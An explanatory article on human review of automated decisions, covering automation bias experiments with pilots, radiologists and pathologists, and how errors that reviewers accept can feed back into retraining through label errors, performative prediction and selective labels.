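# Human review of automated decisions and what happens when unchecked machine errors become training data

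## What a human reviewer does and how the review becomes training data

In human review of automated decisions, or "human in the loop", a person must accept, change or reject a machine's output before it takes effect. Hospitals use it for scans and prescriptions, lenders for loan applications, and developers of language models for the answers their systems write. The reviewer may be a radiologist, a loan officer or a paid annotator, and their job is to stop the machine's errors. In many systems, engineers also store reviewers' answers in a database and use them to train the next version of the machine, so an error that a reviewer misses can harm the person whose case it is and later the model.

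### One scan, from flag to training set

*Integrating AI into radiology workflow* (Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for detecting brain metastases, tumours that have spread to the brain from a cancer elsewhere. Suppose that a patient's MRI scan shows a bright spot that is actually a blood vessel seen end-on. The scanner sends the images to the hospital archive and to the model, which marks the spot as a metastasis and stores its coordinates in an annotation database. A neuroradiologist opens the scan with the mark laid over it and can edit the mark, delete it or leave it. She finds it plausible, so she leaves it in the database and reports a metastasis. At intervals that the hospital chooses, a training server collects the new scans and their annotations, retrains the model and replaces the old version. Because the database does not distinguish the blood vessel from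 the real tumours, the next version is trained on it as a metastasis.

Dikici and colleagues designed the workflow to improve the model, and in their simulated deployment it did. With the model set to find 90% of true metastases, false alarms fell from 14.2 per patient after training on 93 annotated exams to 9.78 after 155 and 9.12 after 217.

The neuroradiologist in this example has two jobs, stopping an error now and supplying information for later training, and she can do one without the other. If she had recognised the vessel and written a correct report but not deleted the mark, she would have protected the patient but left a false example for later training. This lapse is realistic because Dikici and colleagues store the marks separately and do not make reviewing them mandatory. A colleague who relabels old scans a year later supplies good information for training, but too late to help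 the patients.

### The four results of a review

The machine's output is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts it or overrides it, that is, replaces it with another answer. Take 100 yes-or-no outputs, 90 of them right and 10 wrong, and two reviewers who each change five:

| Result of the review | Effect on the decision | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right output | Decision is right | 90 | 85 |
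| Accepts a wrong output (over-reliance) | The machine's error takes effect | 5 | 10 |
| Overrides a wrong output | The reviewer corrects the error | 5 | 0 |
| Overrides a right output (under-reliance) | The reviewer adds an error | 0 | 5 |

Both reviewers have an agreement rate of 95%, meaning they leave that share of outputs unchanged. The correction rate, written c, is the share of the machine's errors that a reviewer corrects. It is 50% for A and zero for B. As a result, 95 decisions are right after A's review and 85 after B's, which is five fewer than if nobody had reviewed them.

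Agreement is easy to count because it does not require knowing the right answer, but it is least informative where errors are rare. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an AI judge, a model that grades another model's writing. The judge agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 medical notes in each of two settings. It catches 90% of unsafe notes where they are common but none where they are rare, because it misses the same number in both settings.

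A count of acceptances also does not show whether reviewers checked the outputs. An acceptance is unverified if the reviewer gives it without comparing the output with other evidence. Unverified acceptances do no damage as long as the machine is right, and they look the same as careful ones in a log.

### Following wrong advice, and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to rely on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

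People who use an automated aid can make two kinds of error because of it. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, defined a commission error as following an automated directive without verifying it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid failed to detect it. She gave 80 students a simulated flying task, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges could not. Of six events that the aid did not announce, they missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 in the group without an aid. On six others, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Although the aid led to these errors, the group that had it did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

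Incorrect AI results can mislead doctors too. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same chest X-rays without AI and then with sham AI results, a few of them deliberately wrong. When the sham result marked a cancer as normal, the share of cancers missed rose from 2.7% to as much as 33.0%. When it marked a healthy chest as abnormal, needless follow-up rose from 51.4% to as much as 86.0%. The study used only five radiologists and twelve falsified results, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The radiologists followed false alarms more often when they believed the hospital would keep the AI's result on file (86.0%) than when they believed it would delete the result (80.5%).

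In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argued against putting all this down to laziness. They had studied software that highlights suspicious areas on mammograms, and found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors, even where readers reported mistrusting the tool. They proposed several mechanisms. In one, false prompts take up so much time and attention that the reader searches the rest of the image less thoroughly. In another, a reader with a borderline case waits to see whether a prompt appears, and does not flag the case when none does. Training readers to be more vigilant would do little to prevent either.

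*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. If both the machine and the doctor miss a tumour, the patient is recorded as healthy and, unlike with a false alarm, there is no flag for an auditor to check later.

### Labels, retraining and two ways to measure a model

A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "metastasis" or "no metastasis" for a spot on a scan. Training fits a model to many labelled examples, and retraining repeats the process after new ones are added. Suppose a hospital trained its model on 1,000 labelled spots and now adds 500 from the past year, including 20 blood vessels wrongly labelled "metastasis". Retraining pushes the model towards calling those vessels metastases, so it may flag more vessels next year. If reviewers accept these labels too, the next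 batch will contain more than 20 such errors. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data on which engineers later train it. Error amplification occurs when the model's own wrong labels make the retrained model worse.

What counts as worse depends on the measure. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that a model marks as positive. For AI systems that read chest X-rays, Bernstein and colleagues cite a figure that works out to 11 false alarms per 100 healthy patients, or 11%. AUC ("area under the curve") measures ranking. It is the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The model ranks three of the four possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. If the hospital lowers its threshold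 for flagging patients from 0.5 to 0.1, both healthy patients get false alarms instead of one, but the AUC is still 0.75.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated repeated retraining on intensive-care records in which the model's false alarms had become positive labels. In one run, the false positive rate kept climbing while the AUC stayed stable, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the feedback loop.

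### What a system can learn from

The simplest feedback record is a log of acceptances and overrides. *High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms* describes a skin-pathology system that exports, for each slide, the model's prediction, the labels of a primary and a secondary dermatopathologist, and any mismatch in diagnosis, for use in updating the model. Every acceptance or override is influenced by the model because it responds to the model's output. Engineers learn more from overrides than from acceptances, because an override at least requires someone to disagree. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted buttons for giving this kind of feedback, mainly to report recurring false alarms, such as those caused by nipple shadows and heart monitor leads. The AI experts in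 the same study stressed that the depth and quality of the feedback matter too.

A specialist's label is independent of the machine only if the specialist recorded it without seeing the machine's output. If the specialist had seen the output, it is a reviewed label, though the specialist's authority makes it look more solid than an unconfirmed one. *ECG-FM*, a model for reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), used both reviewed and machine-generated labels. The reviewed labels came from interpretations that cardiologists had written as corrections to an automated analysis, and the others came straight from machine-generated reports. By contrast, the cancers in the X-ray experiment of Bernstein and colleagues were confirmed by biopsy, and a biopsy result does not depend on an AI system's reading of the image.

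The distinction also affects how hospitals check their systems. According to *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, a fairly common method is to compare the AI's results with the radiologists' reports. If the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing the report, part of the agreement comes from the AI's influence on the report.

Automated decisions often influence later outcomes, such as a death, an infection or a defaulted loan, even though these are facts rather than opinions. As Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, lenders learn whether a person repays only if that person got a loan, so the earlier decision determines which outcomes exist at all. The decision can also change the outcome. A borrower whom a model rates as risky may have to pay a higher interest rate, which makes default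 more likely. Adam and colleagues describe a case in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctors choose palliative care over treatment, and the patient dies, so the record confirms the prediction.

Correct predictions also distort recorded outcomes. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* uses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as its example. If a model warns of sepsis and staff act in time, the patient never develops it. The record then pairs the warning signs with a good outcome, and a model trained on many such records may learn that the signs are harmless. This is called outcome contamination, a change in recorded outcomes that happens because people acted on a prediction, even a correct one.

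Reviewers usually record ratings for systems that write text, because there is seldom one right answer. *Decoding large language models for radiology* describes the procedure. The model produces pairs of outputs, and an expert marks the better of each pair. These judgements are called preference feedback. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, then tune the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The first model influences the feedback because it wrote both outputs in each pair. If both leave out the same fact, the expert's choice between them will not show the omission.

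AI systems can produce text faster than clinicians can read it, and some developers use an AI judge to grade it. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine a note-writing system that omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The judge passes the note because its criteria do not include follow-up instructions, and the note enters the patient's record. If the developers retrain the system on the judge's verdicts, the omission may persist or become more common.

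### A chain of three links

Human review makes later models worse only if three things happen in order: reviewers miss errors, the missed errors enter the training data, and training on that data harms the next model. Most studies test one of these steps, and any of them can fail to happen.

Reviewers do catch errors, but they also miss some. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong machine readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases, with unnecessary drug treatment in 10%. That is a serious failure rate, though far from blind acceptance. The machine may not be to blame for all such errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on pathologists' use of AI, discusses a strict measure of automation bias that counts only cases in which a person's initially correct judgement gave way to a wrong output. It excludes errors the doctor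 would have made anyway. The distinction hardly matters for the training data, because the label is wrong either way.

Missed errors may also never reach the training set. Dikici and colleagues describe two earlier stages of their system at which radiologists see the model's results but cannot send corrections back for retraining. At the first stage, the results stay in a research archive, apart from patients' records. At the second, they enter those records and could still become training data if someone later trains a model on them. Pagan and colleagues note that there is no loop through the training data when an example enters the data set regardless of the decision and the decision has not changed the outcome. A hospital that trained only on independent second readings of randomly chosen scans would come close to meeting these conditions.

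Data shaped by a model's outputs can make the next model much worse, but it can also correct errors. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), models that write chest X-ray reports learned from synthetic reports produced by earlier models. By the fourth generation, their agreement with the original readings had fallen to roughly chance level, and they reported a collapsed lung in 95% of images. That setup is very different from a clinic in which a doctor reads each machine-written report. In a recommender system simulated by Pagan and colleagues, by contrast, feedback from users' clicks gradually removed an initial underestimate of one group's interests.

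Dikici and colleagues found that their system raised fewer false alarms as annotated exams accumulated, but their baseline was a model trained on fewer exams. A comparison with a model trained on the same exams with independent labels would have been more informative. They also tested each model on exams held back from the same collection. If the radiologists had consistently accepted the same kind of blood vessel as a true finding, the test would have scored the model's mistake as a correct answer.

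## The theory of learning from reviewed decisions

The number of wrong labels that get past a reviewer depends on how often the reviewer checks and how well. Let e be the machine's error rate, v the share of its outputs that the reviewer checks against other evidence, and d the share of errors that the reviewer finds when checking. The correction rate is then c = v × d. Let w be the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. On a yes-or-no question, overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one, so the results of the review are:

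- Share of cases with a wrong label: e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w
- Agreement rate: 1 − ec − (1 − e)w

The term e(1 − c) counts the machine's errors that remain after review, and (1 − e)w counts the errors that the reviewer adds. Every override, right or wrong, lowers the agreement rate.

### A reviewer who checks 30% of outputs

Suppose the machine is wrong in 10% of cases. The reviewer checks 30% of its outputs, finds 80% of the errors among them and never overrides a right output. Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong. The reviewer checks 30 of those 100 and corrects 24, so c is 24%. The other 76 enter the database as wrong labels, 7.6% of the total. The reviewer leaves 976 outputs unchanged, so the agreement rate is 97.6%, although the machine is right only 90% of the time. Of the 976 accepted outputs, 900 (92.2%) are right, so an accepted output is only slightly more likely to be right than one that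 hasn't been through review.

The table compares this reviewer with three others who work with the same machine.

| Reviewer | c | w | Wrong labels | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Checks 30% of outputs | 24% | 0% | 7.6% | 97.6% |
| Checks 30% and overrides some right outputs | 24% | 3% | 10.3% | 94.9% |
| Checks every output | 80% | 1% | 2.9% | 91.1% |

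The reviewer who checks every output produces the best labels and has the lowest agreement rate. A better machine can also have the same agreement rate as a worse one. If the better machine is wrong in 2.4% of cases and the reviewer catches every error, agreement is again 97.6%. Distinguishing the two situations requires independent labels for a sample of cases.

Wrong overrides matter because right outputs far outnumber wrong ones. With e at 10% and c at 24%, the review adds more errors than it removes once w passes 2.7%. Correct and wrong overrides may also rise together. In the *Bias in the Loop* (2025) experiment, annotators with a more negative attitude to AI corrected its suggestions more often and also overcorrected more, but they were still more accurate overall on that task.

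The formula c = v × d holds only if wrong outputs are as likely to be checked as right ones. That may not be true when the software shows reviewers where to look. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), people corrected boxes that a model had drawn on images. Those who could see the model's uncertainty edited the low-uncertainty boxes less often than those who could not. This saves effort if the uncertainty estimates are good, but if the model assigns low uncertainty to wrong boxes, reviewers are least likely to check the boxes that most need correcting.

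### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Wrong labels do more harm to the next model when they all concern the same kind of case. Suppose 7.6% of labels are wrong and the errors fall at random. About 92% of the labels for each kind of case are then correct, and a model that learns the most common label for each kind will learn the correct one.

Now suppose that the machine's errors all come from the end-on blood vessels described earlier. These vessels make up 10% of the spots, and the machine calls every one of them a metastasis. A reviewer who corrects 24% of the errors again leaves 7.6% of all labels wrong. Among the vessels, however, 76% of the labels are wrong, so although the corrections help the patients concerned, the retrained model still calls every vessel a metastasis.

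If the machine always gets a yes-or-no question wrong, the share of right labels in the new data equals the correction rate, c. A retrained classifier learns the right answer from the new data only if c is above one half. This assumes that it has plenty of examples, cannot distinguish the corrected vessels from the uncorrected ones, and flags a spot when its estimated chance of metastasis is above 50%. A hospital that flags spots at 20%, to avoid missing tumours, would need reviewers to correct more than 80% of these false alarms. For a kind of tumour that the machine always misses, the same threshold would lower the required correction rate to just above 20%.

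The requirement is also weaker if the machine labels some of the vessels correctly. If it mislabels 60% of them and reviewers never override a correct label, the share of wrong labels is 0.6 × (1 − c), which falls below one half once c exceeds about 17%.

Independent labels can make up for a low correction rate if they concern the same kind of case. Suppose the hospital has n correct independent labels for end-on vessels and r reviewed ones. There are n + cr right labels and (1 − c)r wrong ones, so the right answer is in the majority if

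n > (1 − 2c)r

If c is 24%, a hospital with 100 reviewed vessels needs at least 53 independently labelled vessels. Thousands of independent labels for ordinary tumours would not help, because the model can learn to recognise those tumours and still get the vessels wrong.

Once the model gets vessels right, even a reviewer who accepts everything produces correct labels for them. Careless review can therefore preserve either a bad model or a good one, depending on where the model started. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, 2024) reaches a related conclusion with a more general model, in which people make decisions with a machine's advice and those decisions train the machine's next version. This process can settle at different stable points, where people with the machine's advice do no better than the machine alone.

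### Models of repeated retraining

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, specify exactly how errors become labels. Every truly positive case gets a positive label. A truly negative case gets a positive label with probability p if the model flags it, and otherwise gets a negative label. If reviewers are the only safeguard, p is 1 − c, where c is the share of false alarms they correct. For most of their analysis, they set p to 1, the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a positive label.

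Under this rule, the share of wrong labels is p times the false positive rate times the share of cases that are truly negative. With p at 1, a false positive rate of 1% makes 0.99% of all labels wrong if 99% of patients are healthy, but 0.01% if 1% are healthy. A false positive rate that is safe for one task may therefore be unsafe for another.

Adam and colleagues also compared two ways of halving the number of false alarms that become labels. Correcting half of them at random did less damage to later models than raising the threshold for an alarm, although the number of wrong labels at the first update was about the same. A higher threshold removes only the borderline false alarms, while random correction also fixes some of the confident ones.

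Under the rule of Adam and colleagues, a case keeps its true label unless a false alarm changes it. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, instead mix human labels with labels copied from the model. Their example is photo software that suggests tags. Some people post photos with the suggested tags, others write their own, and developers later train a new version on both kinds. In each round, the data set gains m new human labels and k labels from the model.

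They measure damage by a bias statistic, such as how often the model tags female doctors as nurses. A training method is "consistently calibrated" if the bias of the model's predictions differs from the bias of its training data by no more than a small amount, δ. In that case the total added bias never exceeds

δ × (m + k) / m

however many rounds follow. If δ is one percentage point and half of the new labels are human, the limit is two points. If one new label in 20 is human, it is 20 points.

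The size of δ depends on how the model chooses between plausible answers. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of female healthcare workers, two-thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, with nothing to show which is which. A model that always picks the likeliest answer tags all of them as nurses, and its labels raise the share of nurses in the next data set. A model that tags each worker as a nurse with two-thirds probability leaves the share unchanged.

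The same choice affects the blood vessels. Suppose each new model trains only on the latest batch and calls vessels a metastasis as often as its training labels did, instead of always giving the most common label. After the first review, 76% of the vessels' labels are wrong. The new model is therefore wrong on 76% of vessels, and reviewers again correct 24% of its errors, so 57.8% of labels are wrong in the next batch and 43.9% in the one after. The error rate falls toward zero even though c is well below one half. Meanwhile, the model answers partly at random, which a hospital may not accept.

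Taori and Hashimoto's guarantee depends on human labels that many review systems lack. It assumes m new labels in each round, which follow the same distribution as the original human labels and come from people the model has not influenced. If every radiologist sees the model's output before answering, m is zero and the formula gives no limit. Reviewers' corrections may still help, but the theorem does not cover them. The theorem also measures bias relative to the original human labels, so it does not limit bias already present in them.

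Taori and Hashimoto also assume that the model does not change the cases it receives. In *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, Xie and Zhang (2024) drop this assumption and allow the human labels to be biased. In their example, a college retrains its admissions model every year, and students adapt their applications to the previous model. Some students become better qualified, but the model also accepts some who are unqualified, and it labels everyone it accepts as qualified. Training on these labels makes the next model accept more students. If there are too few human labels, the model eventually accepts everyone. In the experiments, this tended to happen with one human label for every 20 from the model.

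Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, describe the whole cycle as a dynamical system, a rule that turns each state into the next:

f(t + 1) = D(f(t))

Here f(t) is the distribution of the data at step t, and the rule D, which may change over time, stands for everything that happens in one round, from training the model to people's use of its predictions. For numerical predictions such as house prices, the paper tracks the gap between the recorded answer and the prediction. It gives conditions under which the distribution of gaps narrows to a spike at zero (a "delta function") or spreads out without limit (a "zero distribution").

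In the simulations, the gaps grew or shrank depending on how many predictions entered the data and how closely people followed them. When every prediction entered the data and people copied it exactly, the gaps shrank towards zero. When people's answers scattered widely around the predictions, the gaps grew. When only 10% of the new answers came from predictions and people followed them loosely, the gaps hardly changed.

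When the gaps between predictions and recorded answers shrink to zero, the model looks perfect because the recorded answers have become copies of its predictions. Checking an AI system against reports from radiologists who saw its results has a milder form of the same problem. Veprikov and colleagues used only synthetic data and simple regression models, so their simulations illustrate the theory but do not show how often this happens in practice.

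### When a prediction changes the outcome

When a reviewer accepts a machine's error, a false label enters the record, but the facts don't change. A mislabeled blood vessel, for example, is still a blood vessel. Three other mechanisms can cause errors in a retrained model even if every label is true.

| Mechanism | Example | Is the label true? | Would better checking cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted error | A radiologist accepts a mark on a blood vessel | No | Yes |
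| Self-fulfilling prediction | A bank predicts default and charges more interest, and the borrower defaults because of it | Yes | Only if the prediction is wrong and the reviewer stops it before anyone acts |
| Outcome contamination by a correct prediction | A sepsis warning leads to treatment that prevents sepsis | Yes | No |
| Selective labels | A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid | Yes, but only some cases have one | No |

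Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on that model. Each retraining then fits a model to the data that its predecessor helped to produce:

θ(t + 1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

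In repeated risk minimisation, a model is repeatedly retrained on the data its previous version produced, each time to minimise the average loss, a measure of prediction error. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again.

One of their examples, a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, applies equally well to loans. Suppose 70% of a risky group would default at the ordinary interest rate. The bank charges more when it predicts more risk, and every ten points of predicted risk above 50% add two points to the real default rate. A model trained on old data predicts 70%, the bank raises its interest rates, and 74% default. The next model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 75%. The bank's pricing now causes five extra defaults in every 100 loans, but an auditor who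 compared predictions with repayments would find nothing wrong.

The stable model does not have the lowest loss, either. With squared error as the loss, a prediction of about 83% minimizes it in this example, although only 77% of the group would then default. Overstating the risk lowers the loss by pushing the default rate further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict but does not help the borrowers.

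Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so if this ratio is one half, the distance at least halves each round. If ε is larger than γ/β, retraining may never converge.

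These conditions rule out most neural networks, because their loss is not shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) also point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from the best one. If the labels come from reviewers who accept every prediction, then every model is stable and has zero measured error, however bad it is, because the labels always equal the predictions.

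A reviewer can stop a self-fulfilling prediction only before anyone acts on it. If a doctor rejects a false prediction of death before the hospital withdraws treatment, the patient may live and the label will be right. Once the patient has died, the record of the death is accurate, so checking it later won't reveal the false prediction. Adam and colleagues note that asking the doctor afterwards whether the prediction was reasonable is also unreliable, because the prediction may have influenced the doctor's opinion. They suggest recording the doctor's view before and immediately after the prediction for a random sample of patients, and leaving cases with unreliable predictions out of the retraining data.

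Checking predictions cannot prevent outcome contamination, because it comes from acting on correct predictions. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a "self-negating" loop, in which a hospital predicts a readmission and prevents it by arranging extra care. Better reviewers would confirm more of these correct warnings and so change more outcomes.

Perdomo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the outcome always happens when the model predicts a probability below one half and never happens otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever. In a hospital, staff would act on a warning and prevent readmissions, the next model would predict that these patients are safe, staff would stop the extra care, and the patients would be readmitted.

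Adam and colleagues leave such cases out of their definition of error amplification because the cases need different remedies. One remedy is to train the model to predict what would have happened if it had not been used. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, this target stays the same when developers retrain a deployed model. The method needs some data from a setting where the system was not in use, which a hospital may no longer have once every ward relies on the model.

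### When some outcomes never enter the record

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by the part of the system that a decision changes, and they checked their scheme against 24 papers:

- **Sampling loop:** the decision changes who takes part. Speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, so they stop using it, and the developers get even fewer recordings of them.
- **Individual loop:** the decision changes the person, as when recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions.
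- **Feature loop:** the decision changes what the system measures about the person. A borrower who gets a loan and repays it has a higher credit score next time.
- **ML model loop:** the decision determines which examples enter the training or test data. A hiring system learns only about the people whom the company hired.
- **Outcome loop:** the decision changes what happens, as in the loan example.

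They call a loop adversarial if people cause it by responding strategically to the decisions. Their scheme uses one variable for both the outcome and its label, so an accepted error and a self-fulfilling prediction would both count as outcome loops. For human review, the two need separate treatment because a second reader can correct a false label but cannot undo a default that the prediction helped cause.

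Selective labels belong to the ML model loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how much damage they can do, using a model in which one officer patrols two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for recorded crimes in A and black balls for those in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, returns it to the urn and goes to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The officer makes no mistakes and finds crime at its true rate.

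If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits to each settles at a random value that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so the police never learn that the areas are alike. If the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, the police end up going only to B. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimated rates of drug crime for two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California. A fair division would have sent 56.7% of the police to the neighbourhood with the higher estimated rate, but the simulation converged on sending all of them there.

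Checking the crime reports would change nothing, because every report is correct. Information that does not depend on where the police go does help. Residents' own reports provide it, at least if patrols do not affect how often people report crime. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. By their formula, if residents' reports and police discoveries count equally, A gets 46.4% of the visits in the example with rates of 10% and 11%. The correct share is 47.6%, so including residents' reports removes most of the distortion.

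They also propose a correction for the crimes that the police discover themselves. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days and to B on 10%, the department discards 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. The remaining records are in proportion to the true crime rates, because the share of days visited times the share of records kept is the same for both areas (0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B). In the simulations, the correction brought patrols close to the correct division. It may fail if the police find or record crime more readily in one area than in the other.

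A hospital has the same problem if it orders biopsies only for patients its model flags. Even if it checked those patients perfectly, it would not find the tumours the model missed in others. To learn about those tumours, the hospital would also have to follow up some unflagged patients, ideally a random sample.

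## Experiments on whether people correct a wrong machine

Hospitals rarely know which of a machine's outputs were wrong, but researchers running an experiment choose the cases and know the answers. They can therefore measure both the correction rate, c, and the share of correct outputs that reviewers override.

### Flight simulators in the 1990s

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the simulator experiment described earlier. On events where a very reliable but imperfect aid failed, students who had the aid did worse than students without one, and they corrected at most 35% of its wrong recommendations. Their total score was still higher because the aid modestly improved their performance on the events where it worked. An aid can therefore raise the total score while making people worse at handling the few events that need a reviewer.

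In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials, made such errors too. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to say so. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming cues that had not been there, so asking reviewers afterwards is a poor way to find out whether they checked an output.

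### Doctors who see wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and saw a suggested category for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

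The experiment compares the same radiologists' ratings when the suggestion was right and when it was wrong. A radiologist who misrates a mammogram despite a right suggestion has overridden it, so the experiment also measures under-reliance. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two for a set in which 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong (c) | Rated correctly overall |
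|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly, because they lost almost as much accuracy by overriding right suggestions as they gained by correcting wrong ones. If they kept overriding right suggestions and correcting wrong ones at the same rates, they would make the results worse with any machine that was wrong in less than about 28% of cases. Those rates would probably change with a better machine, and radiologists can reasonably disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories, so some overrides counted as wrong may have been defensible. Even so, the experiment is well known for its low correction rates, but it also found that radiologists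 lost accuracy by overriding right suggestions.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) also found that wrong AI marks swayed less experienced readers more, and it included the unaided comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery, in 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers, one unusually stubborn or trusting person could change a group's result.

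*Stuck on Suggestions* used a working model instead of invented advice, so the errors were ones that a real system makes. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with the model's estimates visible. About half of those estimates were highly accurate, and many of the rest were far too high or too low. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

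With the model's help, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But pathologists also use these estimates for a yes-or-no decision, because a common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the model's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

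The paper's headline rate of automation bias, 7%, is these 38 cases as a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the model was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate must be higher among the estimates where this error was possible. However, the experts did not repeat the task without the model, so in some of the 38 cases they might have changed their minds on a second look anyway.

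The experts seldom adopted the model's number. They gave it slightly less weight than their own first estimate (0.44 against 0.55 in a statistical analysis of their answers). This is anchoring, a tendency to stay close to a number one has been shown. If an expert's own estimate is 20% and the model's is 40%, going halfway takes her to 30%, above the threshold for the genetic test. If the true figure is 20%, she has relied too much on the model and turned a right decision into a wrong one. If it is 40%, she has corrected her decision but relied too little on the model, so her estimate is still ten points too low.

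### Overriding without better information

People can do more harm than good when they override advice they have no way to check. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, to predict the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students on a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject, and chose to get an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected the estimates so that the two never differed by more than two percentiles.

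One group had to submit the algorithm's estimates unchanged, and the other could change them. People who could change the estimates chose the algorithm more often (73%, compared with 66% in the other group). They also felt more confident in their predictions, but those predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 in the other group. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, but a safeguard should have reduced the error.

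The participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not rubber-stamping them. But they changed the worst quarter of estimates, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, slightly less often than the better ones (60% compared with 64%). When they did intervene, they also moved the bad estimates less, by 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the better ones.

A likely reason is that participants saw the same facts the model used, so nothing on the screen revealed a large error. If a student with an unpromising profile scored very well, the profile misled both the model and the reviewer. Sele and Chugunova note that experts might intervene better, and that in other systems the reviewer may have even less information than the machine.

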